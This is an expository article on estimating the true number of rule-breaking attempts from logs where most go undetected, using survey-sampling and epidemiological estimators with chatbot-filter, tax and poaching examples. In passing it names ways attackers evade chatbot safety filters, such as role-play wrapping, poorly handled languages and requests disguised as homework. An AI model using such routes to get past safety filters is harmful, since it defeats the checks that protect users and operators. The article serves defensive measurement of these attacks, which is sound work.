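# Estimating Attackers' Behaviour from Logs When Most Attempts Go Undetected

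## What logs record and what must be inferred

Many organisations know about rule-breaking only through the cases they catch. A tax authority has the returns on which its examiners found undeclared income, a national park has a count of the snares its rangers removed, and a chatbot company has the requests its safety filter flagged. Criminologists call the undetected cases the dark figure of crime, a concept that goes back to the nineteenth-century Belgian sociologist Adolphe Quetelet. Estimating the dark figure means inferring its size and composition from records of detected cases only.

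A defender in this position doesn't know how many attempts took place or how attackers divided them among routes. An attempt is one effort by a user to make a system do what its rules forbid, whether or not it succeeds. A route is a target or method open to an attacker. Poachers and tax evaders are "users" only in a loose sense, but the same statistics apply to them, and much of the theory comes from people who studied them.

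Detected cases can mislead as badly about how attempts divide among methods as about the total number of attempts. Suppose a chatbot's filter catches 60% of attempts that wrap a forbidden request in role-play, but only 5% of attempts that put it in a language the filter handles poorly. If it catches 30 role-play attempts and 10 language attempts, attackers made 50 and 200 respectively, even though role-play looks three times as popular among detected cases. Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, described the same distortion in American tax audits, where comparisons of how much each group of taxpayers evades are wrong if some groups get systematically better auditors.

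### The basic identity

A flag is a detector's mark on a logged item as a suspected attempt. The detector can be a classifier, a list of keywords or a human reviewer. Its detection probability is the chance that it detects a real attempt; epidemiologists call this sensitivity and machine-learning researchers call it recall. Its false positive rate is the share of innocent items that it flags. Prevalence is the share of all items that are attempts, and precision is the share of flags that fall on real attempts. These quantities fit together in one line:

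expected flags = attempts × detection probability + innocent items × false positive rate

A detector's precision, the share of flagged requests that are attempts, depends on how common attempts are, so a figure measured on one stream of traffic may not hold for another with a different prevalence. For example, suppose a detector catches 80% of attempts and wrongly flags 1% of innocent requests. In a log of one million requests, of which 1,000 are attempts, it will flag about 800 attempts and 9,990 innocent requests, so its precision is 7.4%. If 50,000 of the million requests are attempts, the same detector will flag about 40,000 attempts and 9,500 innocent requests, and its precision rises to 81%.

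*SITO* (2026), an outside evaluation of a commercial service that screens text for harm, used the service's measured error rates to estimate what share of its flags would be correct if 1% of messages were harmful. In the three categories where the service made any false positives (social engineering, bullying and the recruitment of money mules), the share would be only 18% to 36%. The evaluation treats these figures as provisional because determining precision in deployment requires a platform's own traffic.

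In the same evaluation's test on gambling harm, the service's risk score separated harmful from harmless cases perfectly, but its recommended action missed 14.4% of the harmful ones. A detection probability therefore depends on the whole process from score to flag. Moving the threshold changes that probability even if the underlying model and the attackers' behaviour stay the same.

Estimates also depend on the unit being counted. Manickavasagam (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, defines prevalence as the fraction of user views that went to violating content on a given day, which gives one widely seen post more weight than many that nobody opened. In chat logs, repeated text also affects the count. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 777,453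 English conversations from 2023 for insults, threats, sexual coercion and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a model to break its rules). Most of the conversations came from a site where people compare chatbots. Their pattern list produced 6,403 jailbreak flags but only 2,199 distinct texts. Every pasted copy is an attempt by the definition used here, but a count of the different methods in circulation would be about a third as large.

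### Why 40 detections fit 50 attempts or 4,000

Suppose a log of 100,000 items contains 40 flags. All of the following produce that number on average.

| Attempts | Detection probability | False positive rate | Attempts flagged | Innocent items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 1% | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 25 | 80% | 0.02% | 20 | 20 |
| 0 | any | 0.04% | 0 | 40 |

Reviewing the 40 flags by hand rules out the last two rows, because a reviewer can see which flags fell on innocent items. This is worth doing because false positives can inflate an estimate. Zeng and colleagues' pattern list and the dataset's own harassment labels together flagged 3.00% of user messages, but checking samples of the flags for precision lowered the estimate to 0.90%. However, reviewing flags can only remove false positives, not find missed attacks. Even if all 40 flags are real, the defender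 still cannot tell whether there were 50 attempts, with 10 missed, or 4,000, with 3,960 missed.

In the simplest version of Feinstein's model of tax evasion, the data show only detected evasion. If *p* is the average frequency of evasion and *q* is the average chance that an examiner detects it, the data determine the product *pq* but neither factor alone. High evasion with poor detection can fit the data as well as low evasion with good detection. Computer scientists use the same equation. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys methods for data in which some positive cases are labelled and all other cases, positive or negative, are not. Medical records are one of its examples, because they list the diseases a doctor diagnosed, but a patient without a diagnosis may still be ill. In such data, the labelled share equals prevalence times the fraction of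 positives that are labelled, so anyone who knows the labelled share and one of those two numbers can calculate the other.

The number of attempts is not identifiable from flags alone, meaning that no amount of such data would determine it under the stated assumptions. Ten times as much traffic would give about 400 detections and a tighter estimate of the number of attempts multiplied by the detection rate, but that estimate would fit both 500 attempts with 80% detected and 40,000 with 1% detected.

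Changes in the number of attempts are a little easier to estimate than the number itself. If detections rise from 40 to 60, attempts may have grown by half, or the detector may have improved from catching 10% of them to catching 15%. A defender with good reason to think that the detection probability stayed constant can estimate the growth in attempts without knowing how many there were. Feinstein made a similar point about his own models, in which absolute levels are harder to identify than relative ones.

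### Unrecorded and unrecognised attempts

One way an attempt can escape detection is by leaving no record. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) studies parks where rangers walked limited paths within each square kilometre and had never patrolled many areas. A snare that a ranger finds proves that somebody set it, but an empty database entry may mean either that there was no snare or that no ranger passed close enough to find it, and nobody can tell which from the database alone.

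Some undetected attempts are recorded but not recognised as attacks. When a chatbot's filter misses a harmful request, the log contains its full text alongside innocent requests. Rereading the log can reveal only recorded attempts, and only if the reader can distinguish them from innocent use, which is difficult because a student and an attacker may type the same chemistry question. An AI company can also have unrecorded attempts, for instance where it keeps no logs or where customers run the model on their own machines.

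Tax returns are an intermediate case, because the return is in the file but the proof that it is false may be elsewhere. Feinstein describes a 1976 study in which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, had examiners review certain returns a second time using information records that ordinary auditors did not have. The extra records allowed them to find a considerable amount of evasion that the first audit had missed.

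Zeng and colleagues used two detectors, their pattern list and the full set of moderation labels in the dataset, and at least one of them flagged 4.96% of about 1.5 million user messages. They then examined 29 messages that neither had flagged and found 4 missed cases, or 13.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.5% to 30.6%. If those 29 were typical, even the bottom of the interval would mean about 78,000 missed messages, slightly more than the roughly 74,000 flagged, which include false alarms. Unflagged messages outnumber flagged ones by about twenty to one, so even a low rate of misses among them can mean more missed cases than detected ones. But 29 messages are far too few to support an estimate of the total, and Zeng and colleagues conclude only that recall is "materially incomplete". They also warn against treating rates from a model-comparison site as rates for deployed systems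 in general.

### Detected attempts are a biased sample

If the detected attempts were a fair sample of all attempts, the defender could use them to study the attackers' methods, even without knowing the total number of attempts. Bekker and Davis call this assumption "selected completely at random", meaning that every positive case has the same chance of being labelled, whatever its features. Most methods in their field rely on it, largely because it simplifies the mathematics.

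They also give a formula for the case where the chance of detection depends on an attempt's features. Let *e*(*x*) be the chance of detecting an attempt with features *x*, and let *c* be the average chance over all attempts. The share of detected attempts that have features *x* is then their true share multiplied by *e*(*x*)/*c*. Suppose a system receives 100 careless attempts and 100 careful ones, and detects 60% of the careless and 5% of the careful. It detects 65 of the 200 attempts, so *c* is 32.5%. The factor for careful attempts is 0.05/0.325, or about 0.15, so they make up half of all attempts but only 8% of the detected ones. A defender who used the log to describe the typical attacker would therefore describe the careless kind that the system already stops, although 95 of the 135 attempts that got through were careful.

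There are good reasons to expect a bias in this direction. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, hold that most data of this type suffer from selection bias, for instance because the labelled cases were easier to obtain or more obviously positive. Researchers commonly model this bias by assuming that positives which resemble negatives are less likely to be labelled. In disease data, the resemblance arises because some patients happen to have mild symptoms. Attackers create it deliberately, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as homework, and get better at it with practice.

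*SITO* supports the same conclusion. The service missed subtle harm more often than overt harm, and it did worst on harmful acts that were not yet requests, such as showering a target with affection or trying to move a conversation off the platform. These misses were visible because the test cases had known answers. Subtle harm would have looked fairly rare to an operator who had only the service's flags.

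Checking for selection bias requires some data on offenders who were not caught. Lammers (2014), in *Are Arrested and Non-Arrested Serial Offenders Different?*, used crime-scene DNA, which can link several crimes to one person the police have not arrested, to compare where arrested and non-arrested serial offenders commit their crimes. This method covers only offenders who left DNA behind, so it may still miss the careful ones.

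Selection bias also inflates a detector's score when a team tests it on attempts that earlier versions detected, because the test set contains hardly any of the attempts those versions missed.

### Information that can break the deadlock

Flags give only a product, so the defender needs other information to separate its factors. Four kinds of information can do this, and different fields developed them for their own purposes.

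In a random audit, a method from survey sampling, experts review logged items drawn with known probabilities, whether or not the items were flagged. An audit estimates prevalence without relying on the detector. Manickavasagam's system, for example, draws a new probability sample from all of a platform's views every day. An audit can find unrecognised attempts only if the log recorded them and the reviewers are good enough to identify them.

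Epidemiologists had blood tests and questionnaires with known error rates. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the raw share of positive results is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and set out the correction now known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In the example of the 40 detections, a defender who learned that the detector catches 10% of attempts would estimate 400 attempts. The defender can measure that rate by planting test attacks, called seeded attempts, and checking how many the detector catches. Occasionally, an outside event makes it possible to estimate the detection rate. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed, its former clients came under extra scrutiny, which raised the chance that frauds already under way would come out. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used that increase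 to infer that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. They present their estimate of the undetected share as a lower bound.

Ecologists cannot count the animals in a forest directly, so they estimate the number from overlapping and repeated detections. The less the findings of two independent searches overlap, the more cases remain unfound. Repeated visits to one place give similar evidence. *Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses such a model. When one patrol finds snares and another finds none in the same place and month, the difference is evidence of how often patrols miss them. These methods rely on the searches being independent, which is difficult to ensure. Of the 31,755 messages that Zeng and colleagues' pattern list flagged, the dataset's harassment labels marked only 3,240, mainly because the two detectors look for different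 things, so the small overlap is not proof that a vast number of cases went undetected.

The remaining kind models behaviour and detection together. Economists developed it to study tax evasion and safety violations and called it detection controlled estimation, which Feinstein traces to his own papers of 1989 and 1990. One equation describes how much a taxpayer evades, given income and tax rate, and another describes how much of that evasion an examiner finds, given who the examiner is. Researchers on security games, the branch of game theory about guarding targets with limited patrols, added models of how attackers choose between routes. *Approaches for Estimating Noncompliance* (1999) lists detection controlled estimation alongside intensive study of a subsample and comparison of results from separate datasets and models. Such comparison matters most for the behavioural models, because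 they avoid extra fieldwork by relying more on assumptions. Feinstein advised caution about his absolute detection rates and suggested giving a set of reference cases to a few outstanding examiners to calibrate the others.

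## Auditing a random sample of all traffic

The most direct way to count attempts is to have reviewers read a random sample of the whole log, whether or not the detector flagged the conversations. If they read one conversation in every thousand and find 7 attempts, the log contains about 7,000. This estimate assumes that reviewers label every conversation correctly. Correcting for labelling errors is a separate step.

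### Weighting by inverse probability

Reviewers don't have to sample every item at the same rate, provided that the defender knows each item's chance of selection. Let *π*ᵢ be the probability that item *i* enters the sample, and let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the item is an attempt and 0 if it is innocent. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator of the total is

estimated attempts = sum of *y*ᵢ / *π*ᵢ over all audited items

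An attempt that had a 1 in 50 chance of selection counts as 50 attempts, and one that had a 1 in 500 chance counts as 500. Each attempt in the log adds 1/*π*ᵢ to the estimate if it is selected, which happens with probability *π*ᵢ, and nothing otherwise. Over many repetitions of the audit, each attempt adds 1 on average, so the average estimate equals the true total and the estimator is unbiased. The argument relies only on the selection probabilities, which the defender chose and therefore knows, and not on assumptions about how attackers behave or how good the detector is.

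Horvitz and Thompson published the estimator in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (1952). Hansen and Hurwitz had published a similar result in 1943 for sampling with replacement, where the same item can come up more than once. Their estimator averages *y*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ over all draws, where *p*ᵢ is the chance of selecting item *i* on any one draw. De Waal and Scholtus (2023) explain in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years* that the two results mattered because they showed that sampling with unequal probabilities can still give unbiased estimates, as long as the probabilities are known and none is zero.

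For prevalence, the defender can divide one Hansen–Hurwitz estimate by another:

estimated prevalence = (sum of *x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ) ÷ (sum of *x*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the size of the item in whatever unit the defender counts, such as 1 for a conversation or the number of views for a post. The ratio has a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows. It is useful when the defender doesn't know the denominator, such as the number of conversations about chemistry, because the same sample estimates both it and the numerator.

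Penn State's course lesson *Unequal Probability Sampling* gives an example with three farms that produce 11, 6 and 25 units of wheat, 42 in total. A statistician estimates the total from two draws, and the farms' probabilities of selection in each draw are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Depending on which farms are drawn, the Hansen–Hurwitz estimate ranges from 30 to 50, and the Horvitz–Thompson estimate from about 17 to 55. Both average exactly 42, but an unbiased method can still give a poor estimate in any one audit. This is the main difficulty when attempts are rare.

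### What rarity costs

At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, an audit of 30,000 conversations will find 3 attempts on average, and about one such audit in twenty will find none. A defender who finds none cannot conclude that there were none. If the prevalence is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen items include no attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

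(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a random sample of 30,000 conversations contains no attempts, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000, on the rate of attempts. A log of 10 million conversations could therefore still contain 1,000 attempts.

The rule is common in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* because surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications as if the risk were zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups, such as age and gender groups in drug trials. This limits what a defender can learn about individual routes, because each subgroup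 contains fewer audited conversations and so has a looser bound. If only 1,500 of the 30,000 audited conversations are in a particular language and none is an attempt, the upper bound for that language is 1 in 500.

Estimating the rate of attempts takes far more reading than putting an upper bound on it. The number of rare events in a random sample approximately follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If an audit is expected to find *k* attempts, the standard deviation of the count is √*k* and the relative standard error is 1/√*k*. A relative standard error of 20% therefore requires about 25 attempts. If 1 in 10,000 conversations contains an attempt, that means reading 250,000 conversations, which takes more than 8,000 hours at two minutes each. Halving the error to 10% would take a million conversations. The size of the log makes almost no difference to these figures,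 because precision depends on the number of attempts in the sample.

Social networks routinely face this problem. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2020, all at Facebook) describes audits of the posts that remain on a large network after its filters remove the most obvious violations. For some policies, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 of the remaining posts break the rules. Reviewers label about 1,000 posts per policy each day, so on many days they find no violations. The network pools up to 30 days of labels, roughly 30,000 posts, because its experts thought a longer window would hide sudden rises. For the rarest violations, it gives regulators the upper bound of its estimate.

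The network previously calculated its bounds with the bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the labelled posts. If none of those posts is a violation, no resample can contain one, and the upper bound is zero. Torabi and colleagues replaced the bootstrap with a Bayesian model, which starts from a weak assumption about the violation rate in each band of risk scores and updates it with the labels. They tested the model on simulated labels with a true prevalence of 3 in 10,000. With 30,000 labels, the upper bound was too low in about 2.5% of trials, as intended, but the average interval was 4 in 10,000 wide, wider than the prevalence. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the model tended to overestimate.

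### Sampling by risk score

With equal-probability sampling, reviewers spend nearly all their time on conversations that are plainly innocent. If a detector gives each conversation a risk score, the defender can sample high-scoring ones more heavily and use weights to correct for the imbalance. Because the score then affects only which conversations reviewers read, a poor score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

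According to the variance formula in Penn State's lesson, the Hansen–Hurwitz estimate varies least when *y*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ is nearly constant, so the chance of selection should ideally be proportional to *y*ᵢ. For attempts, this would mean selecting only attempts. A defender who knew which traffic to select would not need an audit, and a risk score is an imperfect substitute for that knowledge.

Every conversation still needs some chance of selection, including those with the lowest scores. If reviewers read only conversations that score above a threshold, attempts below it contribute nothing to the estimate. The detector handles those attempts worst, so the audit would repeat the detector's errors. A tiny chance of selection removes this bias, but a single attempt selected with probability 1 in 100,000 then adds 100,000 to the estimated total.

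### A worked example with ten million conversations

Suppose a log contains 10 million conversations, and a detector gives 100,000 of them a high score. Reviewers audit 2,000 of the high-scoring conversations and 20,000 of the rest.

| Group | Conversations | Audited | Weight | Attempts found | Estimated attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 100,000 | 2,000 | 50 | 16 | 800 | 460 to 1,300 |
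| Low score | 9,900,000 | 20,000 | 495 | 1 | 495 | 12 to 2,760 |

The estimated total is 1,295 attempts, a prevalence of 1.3 in 10,000. Without the weights, the defender would divide 17 attempts by 22,000 audited conversations and get 7.7 in 10,000, which is six times too high.

The intervals come from the Poisson distribution. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* lists limits of 0.0253 and 5.5716 on the true average for a count of one. Multiplying both by the weight of 495 gives 12 to 2,760. For a count of zero, the same table lists an upper limit of 3.69 instead of 3, because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% above its upper end.

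Most of the uncertainty comes from the low-scoring conversations. Each attempt in the sample adds roughly the square of its weight to the variance of the total. The 16 high-scoring attempts together add 16 × 50², or 40,000, while the single low-scoring attempt adds 495², or about 245,000, which is 86% of the variance. The estimated total would have been 800 if the sample had missed that attempt, and 1,790 if it had included a second one like it.

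The standard error of the total is √285,000, or about 534, which is 41% of the estimate. An equal-probability audit of the same size would have had a relative error of about 59%, so using the scores improved precision somewhat. Splitting the 22,000 reviews differently would not improve it much further. A standard result in survey sampling is that the most precise plan samples each group at a rate proportional to the square root of its prevalence. Attempts are 160 times as common in the high-scoring group, so its sampling rate should be about 13 times as high as the other group's. It is already 10 times as high.

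Extra reviews would reduce the standard error more in the low-scoring group than in the high-scoring group. Reading all 100,000 high-scoring conversations would take 98,000 extra reviews and reduce the standard error from 534 to 495. The same number of extra reviews in the low-scoring group would reduce it to about 286. A safety team may find this counterintuitive, because the extra reviews would find hundreds of attempts in the high-scoring group but only about five in the low-scoring group.

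Adding the two upper limits gives 4,060 attempts, which is too pessimistic for a 95% bound because both groups are unlikely to be at their upper limits at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the same warning about combining several bounds from the rule of three.

The audit also leaves the mix of attempts very uncertain. The point estimates imply that 38% of attempts get a low score, but if the high-scoring total is taken as 800, the interval for the low-scoring group allows a share anywhere from under 2% to nearly 80%. The reviewers have only one low-scoring attempt to study, which gives almost no evidence about which methods are common among the rest.

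### Pinterest's daily audit

The image-sharing platform Pinterest has run a score-weighted audit every day for more than a year. In the system that Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues describe, each post that anyone viewed that day gets a sampling weight:

weight = views^*ν* × (score^*γ* + *ε*)

The exponents *ν* and *γ* control how strongly views and risk scores affect selection, and Pinterest sets both to 1. The small constant *ε* keeps every post's chance of selection above zero. Posts without a score get a stand-in such as the day's median, so that new material can still be sampled. A post's chance of selection on each draw is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. The system then applies the Hansen–Hurwitz ratio, with views as the size *x*ᵢ, to estimate the share of views that went to violating posts. The same daily sample also supplies estimates by country, post age and the part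 of the site where people saw the post.

Pinterest monitors precision partly through the effective sample size, a measure of how much the unequal weights cost. If *a*ᵢ is an item's views divided by its selection probability, then

effective sample size = (sum of *a*ᵢ)² ÷ (sum of *a*ᵢ²)

This equals the number of items in the sample when all the *a*ᵢ are equal, and is far smaller when a few are much larger than the others, because those few items largely determine the estimate.

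Dobi and colleagues tested how strongly sampling should depend on the score in a simulation with 300,000 posts, of which 0.5% were violations. With 10,000 labels, raising *γ* from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising *γ* to 4 increased the share to 20% but made the interval 2.9 times as wide as at *γ* = 1. The effective sample size fell to about 1% of the actual one because the occasional low-scoring post in the sample had a very large weight.

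Another simulation made the risk score gradually less accurate. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, as the theory predicts, but the intervals became up to 63% wider because fewer violations were found. The effective sample size barely reflected this, because it is calculated from the weights of all sampled items, whether or not they are violations. In the example of the ten million conversations, it is a high 20,400 out of 22,000, even though most of the uncertainty comes from one conversation. Pinterest's dashboards therefore also show the number of violations found.

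On the live platform, weighting by score multiplied the share of violations in the sample by between 6 and 11.4, compared with weighting by views alone. A large language model labels the items for less than a tenth of the cost of human review, and staff check a random subset. This makes audits of 250,000 items a day conceivable, but when violations are rare, even a small false-positive rate would distort the count.

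Pinterest does not disclose the absolute prevalence of sensitive violations or the accuracy of its models for each policy. It publishes ratios, relative changes and enough detail for others to repeat the simulations. Outsiders can therefore check the method but not the prevalence estimates it produces.

Judging by the published figures, the violations do not seem to be extremely rare. In one policy area, Pinterest labels 10,000 posts a day and can typically detect a 5% change in prevalence. If that means a change from one week to the next, as the alerting method implies, the sample would need about 900 violations a day, or 9% of the posts labelled, just to overcome Poisson noise. Even if score-weighting raised that share elevenfold, the underlying prevalence would be around 0.8%, or 80 in 10,000. A defender looking for attempts with a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 shouldn't expect similar precision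 from a similar labelling budget.

### Conversations that reviewers cannot read or recognise

When attempts are rare, auditors mostly read innocent people's conversations. To find 25 attempts at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, they must read 249,975 conversations that broke no rule. Pinterest reduces the intrusion by labelling posts without user identities, restricting access to the samples and limiting how long it keeps them. It also uses the labels only for measurement, never to act against the person who posted. These protections work only partly for chatbots, because people put names, illnesses and business secrets into the text itself. Removing identifying details may also remove the context a reviewer needs to recognise an attempt.

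A company may promise some customers that nobody will read their conversations, or it may not store them at all. Those conversations have a selection probability of zero, so the estimate covers only the remaining traffic. If 20% of traffic is exempt, weighting the other 80% cannot account for it unless the defender assumes that exempt customers behave like everyone else. That assumption may be wrong, because attackers have a reason to prefer a service that nobody audits.

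Asking users for permission creates a similar difficulty, because people who plan to break the rules are probably less willing to agree. The selection probabilities are then unknown, and de Waal and Scholtus warn that estimates from such samples are likely to suffer from selection bias. Recruiting more volunteers reduces random error but not this bias. User reports are also self-selected. At Pinterest, measured prevalence correlates only weakly with the number of confirmed reports, partly because some users don't report violating content they went looking for.

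Reviewers' ability to recognise attempts also limits the audit. If they recognise every high-scoring attempt but only half of the low-scoring ones, the estimate of 495 in the example above would correspond to about 990 real attempts. A larger audit would narrow the interval around 495 without correcting this underestimate.

Extra reviewers can fix some of these errors. Dobi and colleagues compared reviewers' labels with those of policy experts in two policy areas, and the majority vote of three human reviewers scored 3.4 and 2.7 points higher than a single reviewer on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Voting helps when one reviewer overlooks something the other two notice, but it does little when the conversation lacks the evidence, as when a student and an attacker ask the same question, or when an attacker splits an attempt over several conversations. If reviewers never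 mistake an innocent conversation for an attempt, the audit estimates the number of recognisable attempts in the traffic they were allowed to read, and the true total is at least as high as that number.

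## Correcting the count of flags for misses and false alarms

An audit covers only a small sample of the log, but a detector can scan all of it. The Rogan–Gladen estimator corrects the number of flags for misses and false alarms if the defender knows the detector's sensitivity and false positive rate.

### Deriving the Rogan–Gladen estimator

Let *p* be the prevalence of attempts, *s* the detector's sensitivity and *a* its false positive rate. Dividing the basic identity for expected flags by the number of conversations gives the overall flag rate *f*:

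*f* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*a* = *a* + *p*(*s* − *a*)

Subtracting *a* from both sides and dividing by (*s* − *a*) gives

*p* = (*f* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*)

The numerator removes the flags that would appear even if nobody attacked, and the denominator scales up what remains to allow for misses. Statisticians call *s* − *a* Youden's *J*, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags attempts no more often than innocent conversations.

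Suppose a detector with 30% sensitivity flags 12,000 of 10 million conversations, a flag rate of 0.12%. The estimated number of attempts depends heavily on the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | Expected false alarms | Estimated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40,000 |
| 0.10% | 10,000 | 6,700 |
| 0.11% | 11,000 | 3,350 |
| 0.12% | 12,000 | 0 |

One extra false alarm per 10,000 conversations cuts the estimate from 6,700 to 3,350, and a second reduces it to zero. At a false positive rate of 0.13%, the formula gives a negative number, which analysts usually replace with zero. Such a zero means only that false alarms could account for every flag. If the false positive rate is slightly lower than the defender believes, the log may still contain thousands of attempts.

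The raw number of flags can be higher or lower than the number of attempts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the direction of the error depends on prevalence. Flags outnumber attempts when prevalence is below *a*/(*a* + 1 − *s*), because false alarms then outnumber misses. With a false positive rate *a* of 0.10% and a sensitivity *s* of 30%, the threshold is 0.14%, or about 14,000 attempts in the log.

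### How uncertainty in each input affects the estimate

Defenders have to estimate the error rates from conversations whose true status they know. If they measure the false positive rate on *m*₀ innocent conversations and sensitivity on *m*₁ attempts, the variance of the estimated prevalence is approximately

[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²*a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₀ + *p*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] ÷ (*s* − *a*)²

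where *n* is the number of conversations in the log. The three terms in the square brackets come from the flag rate, the false positive rate and sensitivity respectively. The table applies the formula to the estimate of 6,700 attempts.

| Input | Measured on | Resulting standard error, in attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate, 0.12% | 10 million conversations | 370 |
| False positive rate, 0.10% | 100,000 innocent conversations | 3,340 |
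| Sensitivity, 30% | 100 known attempts | 1,030 |

The combined standard error is about 3,500, so a 95% interval runs from zero to about 13,600. Uncertainty in the false positive rate accounts for 90% of the variance, even though the defender checked 100,000 innocent conversations to measure it. Scanning a larger log would barely help, but checking a million innocent conversations would cut the false positive rate's contribution to the standard error to about 1,060.

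If the defender had checked only 20,000 innocent conversations, the combined standard error would be about 7,600. The uncorrected count of 12,000 flags is only 5,300 away from the true number, so the correction would typically make the estimate worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, traces this warning to epidemiological work from 2003, which found that the corrected figure can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one. Fiedler also stresses the denominator of the variance formula, since halving *J* quadruples the variance even if the other terms stay the same.

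Lee and colleagues adjust the interval for small samples by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each set of known items. They also recommend dividing the labelling budget unevenly between positives and negatives. In the example here, if every label cost the same, the best split under the variance formula would be about 100 innocent conversations for each known attempt.

Where reviewers can tell real attempts from false alarms, there is a cheaper way to deal with false positives. They can label a random sample of the flags to estimate precision, and then calculate

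attempts = flags × precision / sensitivity

With 6,700 attempts in the log, about 2,000 of the 12,000 flags mark real attempts, a precision of 17%. Reviewing 500 random flags would estimate precision well enough to reduce the first two standard errors in the table to one of about 670. It would also measure precision on the log itself, so the defender need not assume that a false positive rate from elsewhere still applies, though the estimated number of attempts would still depend on sensitivity.

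The correction is much more stable when positives are common. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 31,132 "skills", packages of instructions and code that people add to AI agents, and flagged 26.1% as vulnerable, a category that includes careless as well as malicious code. On 200 hand-labelled skills, the scanner caught 52 of 63 vulnerable ones and wrongly flagged 8 of 137 safe ones. The Rogan–Gladen estimate was 26.5%, close to the raw rate because misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. A false positive rate of 5.8% is tolerable when a quarter of all items are positive, but at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, false alarms would far outnumber correct flags.

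Liu and colleagues give a 95% interval of 23.1% to 30.2%, but applying the variance formula to their counts gives a wider one, about 21.5% to 31.5%.

### Why a flag rate of zero says nothing by itself

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. They generated test conversations of five to nine customer turns in English and Mandarin. A language model graded each conversation, and a separate automatic check, called the gate, decided whether it passed. Human reviewers then read the full transcripts. The study concerns faults such as wrong items in a shopping basket, not attacks, but the statistical problem is the same.

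In one batch, reviewers found nine recurring faults, and the gate had caught two of them, a recall of 22% (95% interval 6% to 55%). Zhang and colleagues put pooled recall across batches at about 18%, but use this figure only as an order of magnitude. In another batch of 100 conversations, the gate flagged nothing, but reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

With no flags, *f* is zero and the Rogan–Gladen estimate is zero or negative, whatever the true prevalence. A defender who knows the detector works can still set an upper bound. If sensitivity is 30% and a log of 10 million conversations produces no flags, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10 attempts. But if sensitivity may be zero, there is no upper bound, since a disconnected detector produces no flags at any prevalence.

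The gate in this study failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. It did not use the language model's grades. In a set of 220 conversations, the model reported a suspected bug in 125, and the gate failed none of them. An estimate of the whole system's sensitivity based on the model's ability to detect faults would have been much too high.

Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which a gate flags 10% of conversations. If its recall is 18% to 22% and its false positive rate is between 0 and 5%, then 29% to 56% of conversations are actually faulty. They call this illustrative, partly because nobody had measured the false positive rate. The units also don't match, because their recall is the share of recurring faults that the gate caught at least once, whereas the formula needs the share of faulty conversations that it flagged. A fault that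 occurs in fifty conversations counts as caught if the gate flags just one of them, so recall per conversation could be much lower.

### Measuring sensitivity

A random audit gives the most representative evidence on sensitivity. Reviewers look for attempts in a random sample of conversations, and the defender checks how many of those they find were also flagged. With 6,700 attempts in 10 million conversations, an audit of 22,000 conversations would find only about 15 attempts. If the detector had flagged 5 of them, the 95% interval for sensitivity would run from 15% to 58%. Dividing the 2,000 real flags by those limits gives a range of about 3,400 to 13,000 attempts. Finding 100 attempts would require reading about 150,000 conversations.

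Random audits also tend to overestimate sensitivity, because reviewers miss many of the same subtle attempts that detectors miss. An attempt missed by both is counted as innocent, so it is left out of the sensitivity calculation. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label 80 conversations. One found 15 defective conversations and the other 9, with 8 in common. In 7 of the 8 disagreements, the defect was real and one of them had missed it.

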